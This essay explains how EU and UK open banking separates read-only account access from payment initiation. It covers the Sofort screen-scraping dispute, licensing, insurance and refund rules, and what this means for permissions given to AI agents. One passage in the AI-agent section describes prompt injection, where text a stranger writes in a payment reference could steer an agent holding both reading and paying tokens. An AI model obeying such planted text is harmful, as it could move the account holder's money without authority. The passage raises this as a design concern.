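# Read-only account access and payment initiation: open banking's split as a model for AI agent permissions

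## How an outside service views a bank account or pays from it

Open banking lets the holder of a bank account allow an outside company to use that account over the internet. Some companies only read the account, such as a budgeting app that sorts a customer's transactions into rent, food and travel. Others make payments from it, such as a shop whose checkout sends money straight from the customer's account, without a card. In Europe these are two separate regulated services. *Directive (EU) 2015/2366* (2015), the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), created both. The UK, then a member, wrote the same two services into its Payment Services Regulations 2017 and kept them after it left the EU.

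The account provider is the bank or other institution that holds the customer's payment account. An account information service (AIS) collects and shows data from one or more payment accounts, and the company that runs it is an account information service provider (AISP). A payment initiation service (PIS) orders a payment from the customer's account at another provider, without holding the money, and the company that runs it is a payment initiation service provider (PISP). An AIS needs read access, which is permission to view account data but not to change anything or move money. A PIS needs write access, which is permission to act on an account, above all to start a payment.

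Under PSD2, banks must let customers use either kind of service with an account they can access online, and may not require a contract with the outside company first. The company does need official approval, and in the UK the conditions are stricter for making payments than for viewing accounts, according to *Account information services (AIS) and payment initiation services (PIS)* by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates both services.

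Both services also depend on the bank confirming the customer's identity. Under PSD2, banks do this through strong customer authentication (SCA), which checks at least two of three things: something the customer knows (a password), has (a phone) or is (a fingerprint). These must be independent of each other, so that learning the password doesn't help a thief get the phone.

PSD2 is still the law in the EU, though its successors are nearly finished. A new directive, PSD3, will govern the approval and supervision of payment companies, and a Payment Services Regulation (PSR) will cover customers' rights, authentication and open banking (Agence Europe, *EU countries approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform*, 2026). The Council, which represents the member governments, adopted both texts on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0 (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*,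 2026). A committee of the European Parliament approved the PSR on 1 December, and the full Parliament is due to vote on 14 December. If Parliament approves it, the regulation would not apply until 21 months after it enters into force (The Portugal Brief, *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back*, 2026).

### Connecting a budgeting app

The law leaves the engineering to technical standards. The UK's standard, maintained by a body called Open Banking, is well documented. The outside company's software sends requests to the bank's through an application programming interface (API), which Open Banking's *Specifications* call the "Read/Write API". Every customer journey in Open Banking's *Customer Experience Guidelines* starts in the outside company's app, moves to the bank, where the customer proves her identity, and then returns to the app. The system has carried more than one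 billion payments and 100 billion API calls.

Suppose a customer, Ruth, has two accounts at one bank and installs a budgeting app. The steps below come from Open Banking's *Account and Transaction API Profile*.

Ruth first agrees with the app on what it may see. The app then contacts her bank, identifies itself with a digital certificate, and registers a record of what she agreed to. The record lists the kinds of data, how far back the history goes and, optionally, an end date for access. The data can include balances, money in, money out, direct debits, scheduled payments, statements and Ruth's saved payees. Several of these come in basic and detailed versions. Detailed transactions add each payment's description, the merchant and the other account involved, which may belong to someone who never agreed to share data with the app. At this point the app has seen none of the data, and the bank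 has only the app's record of what Ruth agreed to because it has not yet asked her.

Next, the app redirects Ruth to her bank's website or app, or, in a variant of this step, the bank prompts her on a separate device. The bank authenticates her, with SCA where the rules require it, shows her the request, and lets her choose which of her two accounts it covers. She can accept or refuse the request, but she cannot remove her payees from it and still share her balances. To share fewer kinds of data, she has to arrange that with the app beforehand. Her password and fingerprint go only to the bank, so the app never holds them.

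The bank then sends Ruth back to the app with a code, which the app exchanges for an access token. The token is a string of characters that the app attaches to each later request to show the bank's approval. A password would let the app do whatever Ruth can do, but this token carries a label, "accounts", that limits it to reading. The payment side of the API needs a token with another label.

The app's first request for data always returns the list of accounts that Ruth selected, and further requests return balances and transactions. The bank must refuse requests for anything outside the agreed kinds of data. The app can request data when Ruth isn't present. Her consent to read can be indefinite, and if the app has set no expiry date, the bank must not add one. How often the bank must authenticate her again depends on exemptions in the authentication rules.

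PSD2 also sets limits that a token alone can't fully enforce. The app may access only the accounts Ruth designated, may not ask for "sensitive payment data" (data that a criminal could use for fraud, including login details), and may use what it collects only for the service she requested. The bank's computers can restrict which accounts and kinds of data the app reaches, but they can't monitor what the app does with the data afterward. For that, the customer relies on the law and the company's honesty.

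### Paying a shop from the account

Later Ruth buys a pair of shoes for £60 and chooses pay-by-bank, which pays the shop directly from her bank account instead of by card. The shop's checkout uses a PISP. Open Banking's *Payment Initiation API Profile* lays out steps much like those for the budgeting app, but Ruth approves something very different.

Ruth agrees to pay the shop £60, and the PISP registers that payment with her bank, which it can do while knowing almost nothing about her. Santander notes in its developer documentation that at this stage the bank may not have identified the customer, and the request may not name the account to debit. The PISP cannot view Ruth's account, and no money can move yet.

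The payment initiation service provider (PISP) redirects the customer to her bank, which authenticates her and shows her the payment. She picks the account to pay from, if she hasn't already chosen one, and again accepts or refuses the request as a whole.

When Ruth accepts, the PISP obtains an access token with the label "payments". That label is very broad on its own, because OAuth 2.0, the general internet standard for issuing such tokens, has no standard way to write "£60, to this shop, today" into it. Open Banking therefore keeps the detail in the consent record at the bank. The token shows that the PISP may send payment orders, and the record specifies which payment Ruth approved. Under PSD2, the PISP may not change the amount, the payee or any other feature of the transaction.

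The PISP can next check whether the account has enough money for the payment. This check does not give it access to Ruth's transaction history, which requires the "accounts" label. The PISP then submits the payment order, which instructs the bank to make the payment. The bank replies with a reference number, marks the consent as used, and carries out the payment. The £60 goes from Ruth's bank to the shop's, and the PISP may not hold it at any point.

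The last step is confirmation. The bank's first reply means only that it has received the order, which may still be pending or end in rejection, so the PISP can ask again for the status. A shop wants to know the status before it hands over the shoes, so PSD2 obliges the bank to give the PISP the information it has about the initiation and execution of the payment. Write access therefore includes some read access, but only to information about this payment. The PISP may not store sensitive payment data or ask Ruth for more than the payment requires. It may pass other information about her only to the shop, and only with her explicit consent.

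Put side by side, the permission that can move money is in one respect the smaller of the two. Ruth's approval at the checkout covers a single payment and is then spent. Her approval of the budgeting app may cover years of past transactions and every future one until somebody ends it. (The API also supports standing orders, where one approval covers a series of payments, but the series is part of what the customer approves.)

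### Why viewing and paying carry different risks

Read and write access to a bank's API has a higher financial risk than read-only access, according to Open Banking's *Security Profiles*. That seems right, since only a thief with write access can take money directly. Yet an early draft of the UK security profile, also from Open Banking, set the same technical security requirements for "read" and "write" resources. Under that design, any difference in protection has to come from the consent record and the law.

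If someone pays from Ruth's account without her authority, PSD2 generally obliges her bank to refund her by the end of the next business day. She has much less protection if a fraudster deceives her into approving the payment herself, because EU law then usually treats it as authorised. The PSR would give consumers a right to a refund when a fraudster tricks them by posing as their own bank. The Portugal Brief points out that this right would not extend to someone who pays a stranger posing as a relative, a courier or a police officer. Whether a mistaken payment comes back therefore depends a good deal on how the mistake happened, but when Ruth's £60 does come back, she is financially where she started because money is interchangeable.

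Disclosed data has no equivalent of a refund. If Ruth withdraws her consent, the bank will refuse the app's next request. The bank can also block an outside service if it has evidence of unauthorised or fraudulent access. Both measures only prevent future access. The app already has copies of the data, and since an AISP may act as a broker that supplies data to other companies, they may have copies too. A year of transactions can reveal Ruth's employer, landlord, clinic and place of worship, along with the names of friends who repaid her for dinner. A court could order deletion or award compensation, but anyone who had read the data could still remember it.

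Whether read or write access is riskier depends on the measure of risk. Write access exposes the customer to a larger immediate loss than read access does. The loss from read access is harder to value in money and may never happen, but nobody can reverse it if it does.

### Why designers of AI agents take an interest

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools, with some autonomy, to carry out tasks for a person. Its builder has to decide what it may see and do. In open banking, legislators and engineers have already had to decide this for services that access bank accounts. A designer could copy several parts of their approach: separate tokens for reading and paying, login details that never leave the bank, and an approval screen that the company requesting approval does not control.

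The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) is paying attention to the same boundary in AI agents. In November 2026 it published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out its expectations for companies that develop or deploy these agents in finance. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that its main concern is agents that move on from informing customers to moving their money, arranging loans or investing for them. The FCA also wants agents to have clear limits, according to *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026). *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the planned framework would cover an agent's identity, the authority a customer delegates to it, accountability and execution.

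The comparison has a weakness, because a conventional budgeting app runs the code its developers wrote whatever the transactions contain, but an AI agent chooses its next step partly based on what it reads. Strangers can write some of that text, for instance in the reference line of a payment, and the agent may wrongly treat it as an instruction, which is known as prompt injection. If one agent holds both a reading token and a paying token, the bank can keep the tokens separate but cannot control how the agent's reading affects its payments.

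There are five main views about where the controls belong. The first is that viewing an account and paying from it do different kinds of harm, so a company should need a separate licence for each. The second is that the bank should check a payment more strictly the riskier it is, whatever licence the company holds. The third is that general payment law, consumer law and private contracts are enough without a special licence. The fourth is that the law takes too little account of the harm done by viewing alone, so read-only access needs stricter limits. The fifth is that an AI agent should have a standing mandate, because an agent that has to ask before every payment saves the customer little work. The customer grants this mandate once, for many later payments within stated limits, and can withdraw it.

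## One password for viewing and paying, before PSD2

The tokens and consent records in Ruth's two examples are fairly new. From about 2005, Sofort, a start-up near Munich, let people pay online shops directly from their bank accounts using their bank login details. Trustly, founded in Sweden in 2008, built its early European business on the same idea. The first Payment Services Directive, of 2007, did not apply to companies that started payments without holding the money, because legislators saw no reason to supervise them.

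### Logging in as the customer

In 2010, German banks gave each online customer a PIN, a fixed password that opened the account. To confirm a transaction, the customer also entered a single-use code called a TAN, or transaction authentication number.

At the checkout Ruth chooses Sofort, names her bank and types her PIN into Sofort's page. Sofort's software uses the PIN to log in to the bank as Ruth. It can look at her balance and past transactions to judge whether a transfer is likely to go through. It then fills in a transfer of €60 to the shop. The bank asks for a TAN, Ruth types one into Sofort's page, and Sofort passes it on. Sofort then tells the shop that the transfer is on its way and that it can send the shoes. Frank Müller, a payments lawyer, describes much the same routine in solarisBank's *Part 2* and stresses that Sofort never handled the money. Using software to work through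 a bank's customer pages like this, without a dedicated interface, is called "screen scraping".

Sofort offered to make one transfer, but the bank didn't limit it to that. With the PIN, its software could open any page Ruth could, including her statements and any other accounts under the same login. The PIN also kept working after she received her shoes, so anyone who obtained a copy could keep viewing her accounts until she changed it.

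The TAN limited payments, since each one worked only once. But many customers took their TANs from a printed list, and a TAN from a list confirmed whatever order the bank had just received, for any amount and to any payee. Ruth would have seen the €60 on Sofort's page, but she couldn't check that Sofort had sent the bank the same figure. Some newer systems made that check possible by texting the TAN together with the amount and the payee's account. So the same login let Sofort view the account and make payments, and the payment stayed at €60 mostly because Sofort was honest.

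The bank could not easily tell whether Ruth or Sofort had logged in. In 2017, the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents Germany's states, was still concerned about this. In its comments on the bill that brought PSD2 into German law, it asked that banks be able to see whether the customer or a payment service was using the account. Banks have the same problem today when an AI agent logs in with its user's password.

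### How many people used it, and what it read

Sofort became popular, though mostly as a second choice. *E-Payment* (2017), by Germany's consumer advice centres (Verbraucherzentralen), reports an autumn 2016 telephone survey of 1,619 online shoppers, in which 49% had paid with Sofort at some point and 75% with PayPal. But Sofort carried only 2.5% of German online retail turnover in 2015, compared with 19.6% for PayPal, 12% for credit cards and 29% for purchases on invoice.

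There is much less evidence on fraud. The banks called the method dangerous and Sofort called it safe, but neither side appears to have published a fraud rate for those years. In 2016 the Verbraucherzentralen collected complaints about online payment companies. Many concerned identity theft, typically a demand for money from a payment company that the victim had never used. The banks had warned about a different harm, in which a thief gets hold of someone's PIN and empties the account.

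How much account data Sofort read is also poorly documented. Jochen Siegert writes in Payment & Banking's *The Federal Court of Justice-defeat of the German Banking Associations* that it read significantly more than the payment required, but he doesn't list what it read or give any figures. Still, his article is otherwise a polemic against the banks, so he had little reason to invent a point in their favour.

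Sofort had a business reason to read at least some account data. According to Siegert, it did not fully guarantee payment to shops, and a shop wants to know whether the money will come before it sends out goods. A yes or no from the bank would have answered that question while disclosing far less (PISPs in the UK can now ask for this), but Sofort had no such arrangement with the banks and instead had Ruth's PIN, which gave access to everything.

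### Why the banks told customers not to share their PINs

In 2006, soon after Sofort entered the market, the joint committee of Germany's banking associations began drafting new terms for online banking. It adopted them in August 2009 and recommended them to the associations' members, and banks across the country put them into their contracts. Customers could now enter a PIN or TAN only on websites agreed with the bank. The terms gave online shops' pages as an example of where they could not.

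A customer who had entered her details on what was recognisably another site could be found grossly negligent. She would then bear the whole loss from any unauthorised payments made before she reported the problem. Few people will have read the clause, but the banks also warned customers publicly, and Siegert suggests that Sofort might have grown much larger without those warnings.

The banking associations BdB, BVR and DSGV gave the banks' reasons in *Entscheidung des OLG Düsseldorf zur Empfehlung von Sicherheitsklauseln der Kreditwirtschaft beim Online-Banking* (2019). They called the PIN and TAN the "keys" to the customer's account and argued that if other people could get them, someone would use them to view account data or move money without permission.

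The banks had reasons beyond self-interest. A customer can remember and follow a rule never to type her PIN anywhere but at the bank. Once she makes an exception for Sofort, she also has to recognise a forged copy of Sofort's page, which is much harder. The bank had no contract with Sofort and no right to inspect its computers. Banks also worried about liability, even after legislators stepped in. Müller reports their complaint that PSD2 would make them open accounts to companies they did not control and then be the first to pay if something went wrong.

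Sofort's case rested on competition. Shops paid noticeably less for a Sofort payment than for one by card or PayPal, and they learned quickly that the customer had ordered the transfer. A ban on sharing the PIN would have left a company like this without a product.

The banks were also not neutral in protecting the PIN. They launched their own online payment method, Giropay, at about the time Sofort started. According to Payment & Banking, they had also tolerated customers typing their login details into outside banking software for decades. Some banks even had apps in which customers could enter their logins for other banks.

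### The Cartel Office's decision of 2016

Sofort complained to the Bundeskartellamt, the Federal Cartel Office, which opened proceedings against the banking committee and its associations in July 2010. On 29 June 2016, the office found that the clauses broke both German and European competition law (Bundeskartellamt, *Restriction of online payment services by German banking industry*, 2016).

The associations had argued that they only recommended the terms and left each bank free to choose. The Cartel Office rejected this argument. The associations had spent years exchanging drafts of the text with their members, and they wanted a standard that every bank would follow. Competition law treats such a recommendation as a joint decision, at least once the members have carried it out.

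The Cartel Office then sought to show that the clauses were aimed at competitors. It relied partly on the committee's internal papers, which showed that the drafters had worded the customer's duties to restrict independent payment services without restricting the banks' own products. The terms allowed StarMoney, for example, a banking program from the savings banks' group that also depended on the customer's login.

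That also defeated the banks' security defence. The Bundeskartellamt accepted that banks had a legitimate interest in keeping online banking safe. But a bank that thought it too dangerous to enter a PIN in other companies' software would have had to forbid it in software it favoured too, so the clauses were not part of any consistent security plan.

The Cartel Office declared the clauses illegal but did not tell the banks what to replace them with, and it suspended immediate enforcement at the banks' request. PSD2 had already been adopted, and Germany had until January 2018 to bring it into national law, so detailed rules were coming anyway.

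The associations appealed, and the Higher Regional Court in Düsseldorf ruled against them on 30 January 2019. The court considered each danger, including the risk that customers would fall for phishing (forged pages or messages that trick people into giving up their passwords) and the risk that a payment service would misuse the PIN. It concluded that a ban without exceptions went well beyond what these dangers required. The banks could, for instance, have made the customer's share of a loss depend on how careless she had been. The court called the security argument a pretext. The BdB, BVR and DSGV said the same day that they disagreed, but they later also lost at the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court.

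These rulings established that the banks had no consistent reason to forbid customers from giving Sofort a PIN while letting them give it to others. None of them established that giving Sofort a PIN was safe. A uniform ban that also covered StarMoney and the banks' own apps would have been harder to attack as discrimination, although the Düsseldorf court's point about milder measures would still have counted against it.

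### Sofort as the only free way to pay

A second dispute reached the Federal Court of Justice sooner and went less well for Sofort. A subsidiary of the railway company Deutsche Bahn sold flights on a website. Martin Rätze of Trusted Shops, a company that certifies online shops, explains in ePages' *Sofortüberweisung darf weiterhin angeboten werden* that customers could pay by credit card for an extra charge or use Sofort for free. The federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv) sued.

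German law let a business charge for a payment method only if the customer also had a free one that was customary and reasonable. In June 2015, the regional court in Frankfurt sided with the consumer federation. The court thought the site should also have considered cash, debit cards, ordinary transfers or direct debits, according to Forderungsmanagement professionell's *Nur ein Zahlungsweg reicht nicht aus* (2016). The appeal court reversed the ruling, stressing how widespread Sofort was.

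On 18 July 2017 the Federal Court of Justice restored the first ruling. Sofort might be common, but a customer could use it only by giving her PIN and TAN to a third party, which her contract with her bank forbade. According to a Mondaq article based on the consumer federation's press release, the court reasoned that a payment method is unreasonable if it makes the customer break that contract. Forderungsmanagement professionell's *Zahlungssysteme bei Verstoß gegen Banken-AGB unzumutbar* (2017) notes that the court also listed extra effort, delay and security concerns among the things that could make a method unreasonable. Shops could still offer Sofort as long as customers had another free way to pay.

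This seems to conflict with the Cartel Office's decision. The office found the clauses illegal in 2016, yet a year later the highest civil court treated customers' breach of them as a reason to rule against Sofort. The two decisions are probably compatible because Ruth could not be sure in the summer of 2017 that the clause was void. It was still in her contract, the banks' appeal was pending, and the Cartel Office had suspended enforcement. The clause might turn out to be void, but a shop that offers her only one free way to pay should not make her take that risk.

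### What legislators took from the dispute

EU legislators adopted PSD2 in November 2015 without waiting for the German courts, seven months before the Cartel Office's decision. They knew about the case. The Cartel Office had informed the European Commission in March 2011, and a study for the Commission on reforming the first directive cited the office's provisional view that the clauses were unlawful. The Commission had also looked into a complaint from Sofort about payment standards set by European banks. It closed that inquiry in 2013, after the banks' standards body promised not to shut out independent services.

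According to Müller, Sofort was one of the models for the new rules. Supervision had depended on whether a company held the customer's money. Sofort never did, but it could see into an account and start a payment from it. PSD2 therefore made account access alone a reason for supervision. Under the directive, banks also no longer decide who gets access. Their terms may still protect a customer's login details, but not in a way that discourages her from using an approved service.

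Companies that only viewed accounts had not been central to the German dispute, but legislators regulated them too because, according to Müller, several accounts together can reveal a lot about a person. *Of Primordial Soup, New Payment Services And #PSD2* (2014), a legal blog post, noted that the draft directive imposed lighter requirements on these companies than on payment services, and doubted whether regulating either was worth the cost.

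So the law separated viewing from paying, which Sofort had done with a single login, but the technology took longer to change. PSD2's drafters still assumed that outside services would usually rely on bank-issued login details. When the European Banking Authority, which wrote the technical standards, tried to end screen scraping, payment companies objected and won a transition period. The Bundesrat wanted German law to go further, and suggested separate login details and technical routes for customers and payment services, with similar protection where a service only viewed the account. Until the banks had working interfaces, a company with permission only to view Ruth's account could still be logging in with the same PIN as a company with permission to pay from it.

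## The case for separate licences for viewing and paying

A licence determines what a company must show before it starts, which requests a bank can reject, and who has money available when a payment goes wrong. It is therefore more than paperwork, even when companies with different licences could log in with the same PIN.

The legislators explained in the preamble to PSD2 that they wanted a payment company's obligations to be proportionate to the risks of its business. A company that holds customers' money can lose it or go bankrupt while holding it. A PISP never holds the money but can send it to the wrong place, so the legislators rated companies that only start payments a "medium risk" when setting their capital requirements. An AISP can leak or misuse data but can't hold or move money, so it got a lighter set of rules, mostly about security and insurance.

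### What each company has to show

A company that wants to start payments must obtain authorisation as a payment institution. The national authority examines how the company is run and whether its shareholders are suitable, and has three months to decide. Anyone who wants to acquire 20% of the company must tell the authority first. Under Article 7, the company also needs €50,000 in initial capital, and its capital may never fall below that.

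Article 33 exempts companies that only view accounts from most of these requirements. Such a company registers instead of seeking authorisation, and individuals can register too. It needs no minimum capital, nobody vets its shareholders, and it doesn't have to name its auditors. It still has to describe its management and security measures and take out insurance. Once registered, it can offer its service throughout the EU, like an authorised company. The UK has the same arrangement.

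The capital requirement is small. It would cover only 62 unauthorised payments of €800, so it probably does more to screen out companies with no backing than to pay for losses. Initial capital requirements also don't strictly follow risk. A company that only remits money needs just €20,000 at the start, even though it takes customers' cash. But it must also keep customers' money separate and hold capital that grows with its business, while PSD2 requires neither of a company that only starts payments.

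Approval also lets a bank check which services a company may provide. Each country keeps a public register of the services each company is approved to provide, and the European Banking Authority (EBA) runs a central one. A PISP must identify itself to the bank for every payment, and an AISP for every session. A bank can therefore reject a payment order from a company registered only to view accounts. If a bank shuts out a company over fraudulent access, it must report the incident to its regulator immediately, which can protect other banks' customers.

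PSD2's limits on data use, in Articles 66 and 67, follow the same logic, but they restrict payment initiation more tightly than account access. A £60 payment for shoes requires little data. An AISP's work isn't tied to a single transaction, so an app that promises Ruth a complete picture of her finances can justify reading nearly everything in the accounts she designates.

### A card issuer's yes or no

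PSD2 has a third role, with less access to the account than either of the others. Suppose Ruth buys a €40 lamp with a debit card that draws on her bank account but comes from a company other than her bank. The card issuer will have to collect the €40 from her bank later, so it wants to know whether the money is there. Under Article 65 it can ask the bank, which must immediately answer yes or no, without giving the balance. The legislators hoped this would let more companies issue cards and compete with banks.

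Ruth must already have given her bank permission to answer this issuer. The issuer may not store the answer or use it for anything except the purchase. She can ask her bank who made the request and how the bank replied.

A company allowed to ask repeatedly could still get a good estimate of Ruth's balance from yes-or-no answers, by asking whether she has €1,000, then €500, then €750. PSD2 prevents this by allowing a question only when Ruth has started a card purchase for that exact amount.

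This much privacy makes the answer less useful to the issuer. The bank is not allowed to set the €40 aside, so Ruth could spend it elsewhere before the issuer collects it. The issuer also needs more capital than a PISP (€125,000 if it is a payment institution), even though it learns almost nothing about the account. It needs that capital because it issues cards. PSD2 sets capital requirements by what a company could do with money, with little regard to how much account information it can see.

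### How much insurance a company needs

Article 5 requires both AISPs and PISPs to hold professional indemnity insurance or a comparable guarantee. The legislators thought full capital requirements would be excessive for companies that hold no customer money, but wanted them to be able to pay for their mistakes. A PISP's policy covers its share of the cost when a payment goes wrong, while an AISP's covers its liability to the bank or the customer when somebody accesses or uses account data without permission.

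EBA's *Guidelines on professional indemnity insurance under PSD2* (2017) set out how to calculate the minimum. The formula adds three amounts:

minimum cover = risk profile + type of activity + size of activity

The risk profile combines the refund requests a company received in the past year with an amount based on how many payments it started or accounts it accessed. The amount for type of activity is zero if the company offers only one of the two services and has no other business, and usually €50,000 if it also has an unrelated business. The EBA measures size by the total value of payments for a PISP and by the number of clients for an AISP.

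The formula applies percentages that fall as the business grows. For example, a PISP might have started 200,000 payments last year, worth €12 million in total, and received €20,000 in refund requests. The formula takes 40% of the first 10,000 payments, 25% of the next 90,000 and 10% of the remaining 100,000, which gives 36,500, and treats the result as euros. Applying the same method to the €12 million, with different bands, gives €975,500. The table compares this company with an AISP that has 100,000 clients, accessed 200,000 accounts and received no refund requests, and with a newcomer that has no forecasts.

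| Part of the formula | Newcomer, either service | Established PISP | Established AISP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund requests | €50,000 | €20,000 | €0 |
| Number of payments or accounts | €50,000 | €36,500 | €36,500 |
| Value of payments, or number of clients | €50,000 | €975,500 | €11,515 |
| Minimum cover per year | €150,000 | €1,032,000 | €48,015 |

The PISP needs more than 20 times as much cover as the AISP, which fits the legislators' idea that a company able to move money can do more damage. But the AISP's minimum cover comes to 48 cents per client. If a leak cost each of its 100,000 clients only €10, the minimum policy would pay less than 5% of the €1 million total.

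The AISP with 100,000 clients also needs less cover than one with no clients yet, because the €50,000 amounts in the newcomer's column are minimums for companies with no track record. The EBA took the figure from the PISP's initial capital, according to its *Final Report on Guidelines on professional indemnity insurance under PSD2* (2017). Once the AISP has a year of real figures, the minimums no longer apply and its required cover drops by two thirds.

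The formula also becomes less sensitive to risk in its highest band. The EBA's draft applied a rate of 2.5% to that band, but the EBA cut it to 0.025% after companies objected that the largest of them would need enormous insurance policies. For a PISP that starts €1 billion of payments a year, the part above €10 million now adds €247,500 to the required cover, instead of €24.75 million under the draft.

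Several companies and associations told the EBA during its consultation that nobody had enough experience yet to judge whether starting payments was riskier than viewing accounts, so the numbers were an informed guess. Others warned that in some countries no insurer sold the required policy. The EBA replied that the insurance market would probably grow along with the services. That was reasonable, but it did little to help companies that needed a policy before they could open.

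### One check for months of viewing, one for each payment

The rules also treat viewing and paying differently when Ruth proves her identity. Article 97 requires SCA both when she views her account online and when she starts a payment. When she views it through an AISP, however, the bank checks her the first time and again after 180 days. Since July 2023, EU banks may not ask for SCA in between while the app reads only the balance or the last 90 days of transactions, as Better Regulation's *Access to the payment account information through an account information service provider* (2023) sets out. The interval was previously 90 days, and EBA's *Final Report on the amendment of the RTS on SCACSC* (2022) proposed doubling it to better balance security and competition.

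A payment normally needs its own check, though some low-risk payments are exempt. For online payments, the check must also include dynamic linking, which ties the authentication code to one amount and one payee. The bank shows Ruth the amount, €60, and the name of the shop, and her approval produces a code that works only for that payment. If the PISP, or a criminal who has broken into its computers, changes the amount to €600 or changes the payee, the code no longer matches and the bank rejects the order.

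Dynamic linking removes most of the trust that Ruth had to place in Sofort when she used printed TANs. It doesn't protect her if a fraudster persuades her to approve a payment to him, because her screen shows the amount and payee he wants.

There are good practical reasons to treat viewing differently from paying. A budgeting app may update its figures overnight, and Ruth would soon stop using one that woke her to approve each update. When she pays at a checkout, she is already present and a check takes seconds. Viewing also has no amount or payee to tie a code to. The bank could tie a code to particular accounts and dates, but the more serious risk is that access continues after Ruth has forgotten about it, which a periodic check addresses directly. However, an app that turns dishonest the day after a check still has almost six months of access before the next one.

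### Who pays for an unauthorised payment of €800

Suppose Ruth has an account in the EU. She finds that €800 has gone to a company she has never heard of, through a payment initiation service provider (PISP) she doesn't remember using.

Ruth complains to her bank and can let it deal with the PISP. She must complain without undue delay and within 13 months of the payment. Under Article 73 the bank must refund the €800 immediately, and no later than the end of Tuesday, even though another company sent the order. It must also backdate the refund so that she loses no interest. The bank may delay only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud, which the preamble specifies as fraud by Ruth, and reports those grounds to the authority in writing.

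If a customer denies approving a payment, Article 72 requires the payment initiation service provider to prove that, in the part of the process it controlled, the payment was properly authenticated, accurately recorded and free of technical faults. A record that someone used the customer's login details is not necessarily enough to show that the customer authorised the payment. Anyone who accuses the customer of fraud or gross negligence needs further evidence.

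Who finally bears the loss depends on what happened:

- **A fault at the PISP caused the payment.** The PISP must immediately pay the bank €800, plus any losses the refund caused. Ruth pays nothing.
- **A thief used Ruth's stolen phone, and the PISP's systems worked properly.** The bank can't recover the money from the PISP. Under Article 74 Ruth may have to bear up to €50, which leaves the bank with €750. She pays nothing if she couldn't have noticed the theft before the payment, or if her bank didn't require SCA.
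- **Ruth had taped her PIN to the phone.** This is probably gross negligence, since the preamble gives a very similar example. She could lose the whole €800.

Article 90 applies if Ruth did approve €800 for her landlord but the payment failed or arrived late. The bank again has to put things right with her first. The PISP must then prove that the bank received the order and that nothing went wrong on the PISP's side. If the PISP was at fault, it compensates the bank.

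Under these rules, Ruth does not have to work out which company made the mistake. However, banks must pay first for mistakes by companies they did not choose, as they had earlier complained they would. Legislators responded by requiring a PISP's insurance to cover these debts to banks.

That answer works less well for large accidents than for small ones. A new PISP may have only €50,000 in capital and €150,000 in insurance cover, enough for 250 payments of €800. If a flaw in its software sent 1,000 such payments, customers would get their €800,000 back from their banks, but the banks could count on recovering only €200,000. The refund rule protects Ruth whatever happens to the PISP, but her bank is exposed to large losses until the PISP's insurance grows.

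### A data leak at the budgeting app

Now suppose a hacker copies two years of Ruth's transactions from her budgeting app. Almost none of these rules apply, because Article 33 exempts companies that only view accounts from the articles on refunds and recovery. PSD2 doesn't set an amount the app must pay or a deadline for paying it, and it doesn't require the app to prove that its systems worked. The duty to answer complaints within 15 business days doesn't apply to the app either.

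The app must report a major security incident to the authority without undue delay, and it must tell Ruth if the incident may harm her financial interests. To get compensation, she has to rely on data protection law or her contract with the app, and she would normally have to show that the leak harmed her.

The hacker could also use the leaked information to take €800 from Ruth's account without her approval. Her bank would still have to refund her by the next business day. Article 92 lets the bank recover the money from another payment company, but not from one that only views accounts. To recover it from the app, the bank would need a claim under some other law and would have to trace the theft to this leak. The app's insurance is supposed to cover liability to banks, but the insurer pays only if the app is liable.

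Some of this difference is justified. A bank can reverse an unauthorised payment by Tuesday because the payment has an exact amount and date, but nobody can work out by then what two years of transactions were worth. That is a good reason not to require a next-day refund, but a much weaker one for leaving the burden of proof with Ruth, who knows even less about the app's computers than about the PISP's.

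### What PSD3 and the PSR would change

The reform keeps viewing and paying as two regulated services. Each country will write PSD3 into its own law, but the PSR, which sets the rules for companies' conduct, will apply directly. One reason for the change is that some payment companies made their home in the country with the most convenient reading of PSD2 and then operated elsewhere from there, according to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Companies will still have some reason to choose a home country this way, because the rules on approval remain in a directive.

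The PSR text also states that neither service is merely a technical one, so a company can't avoid the rules by claiming that it only supplies software. Suppliers that really do provide only technology don't need a licence, but they are liable, up to the amount of the transaction, if they fail to support strong customer authentication (SCA). Legislators have started to impose liability without requiring a licence, at least for companies that don't deal directly with the customer.

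The Council text also redefines which accounts outside services can access. A payment account will be one that lets the customer both send money to other people and receive it from them, which excludes savings accounts that can't do this. So Ruth's right to have an app view an account will depend on whether she can pay from it. That is a strange test for a service that only reads account data, especially since her savings may be what she most wants a budgeting app to include.

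The card issuer's yes-or-no check will probably disappear as a separate role, since the European Commission's 2023 proposal for the PSR had no equivalent of Article 65. To address the shortage of insurance, the Commission's PSD3 proposal from the same year would have let new AISPs and PISPs hold €50,000 in capital instead of a policy until they started business.

None of this is law yet because the full Parliament still has to vote, but big changes at that stage look unlikely. Parliament's economic committee backed the PSD3 agreement in May by 55 votes to 3, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026). Berryman notes that the committee's chair planned to recommend the Council's text without amendments. Countries would have 21 months from publication to bring PSD3 into national law, and the PSR would take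 effect in stages between 18 and 21 months after publication, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ue*, a news agency report from the day of the Council's vote.

### A company that does both

Many useful products need both to view an account and to pay from it. An app might notice that Ruth has €200 left at the end of the month and offer to move it to her savings. An obvious objection to separate licences is that the company behind such an app must obtain two for one product.

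A company that offers both services applies once, for a single authorisation that lists both. Registration under Article 33 is only for companies that do nothing but view accounts. The minimum capital for a company offering both is still €50,000. The extra cost is insurance, because the EBA calculates the cover for each service separately and adds the results. A newcomer therefore needs €300,000 of cover instead of €150,000.

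Adding the two amounts assumes that the worst could happen to both services in the same year. That is cautious but defensible, since one break-in could expose customers' data and interfere with their payments. The companies' better complaint was that banks can offer both services without buying this insurance. The EBA answered that banks already meet much heavier capital requirements and that PSD2 gave it no power to extend the rule to them. Both points are correct, but they don't help a start-up that can't find an insurer.

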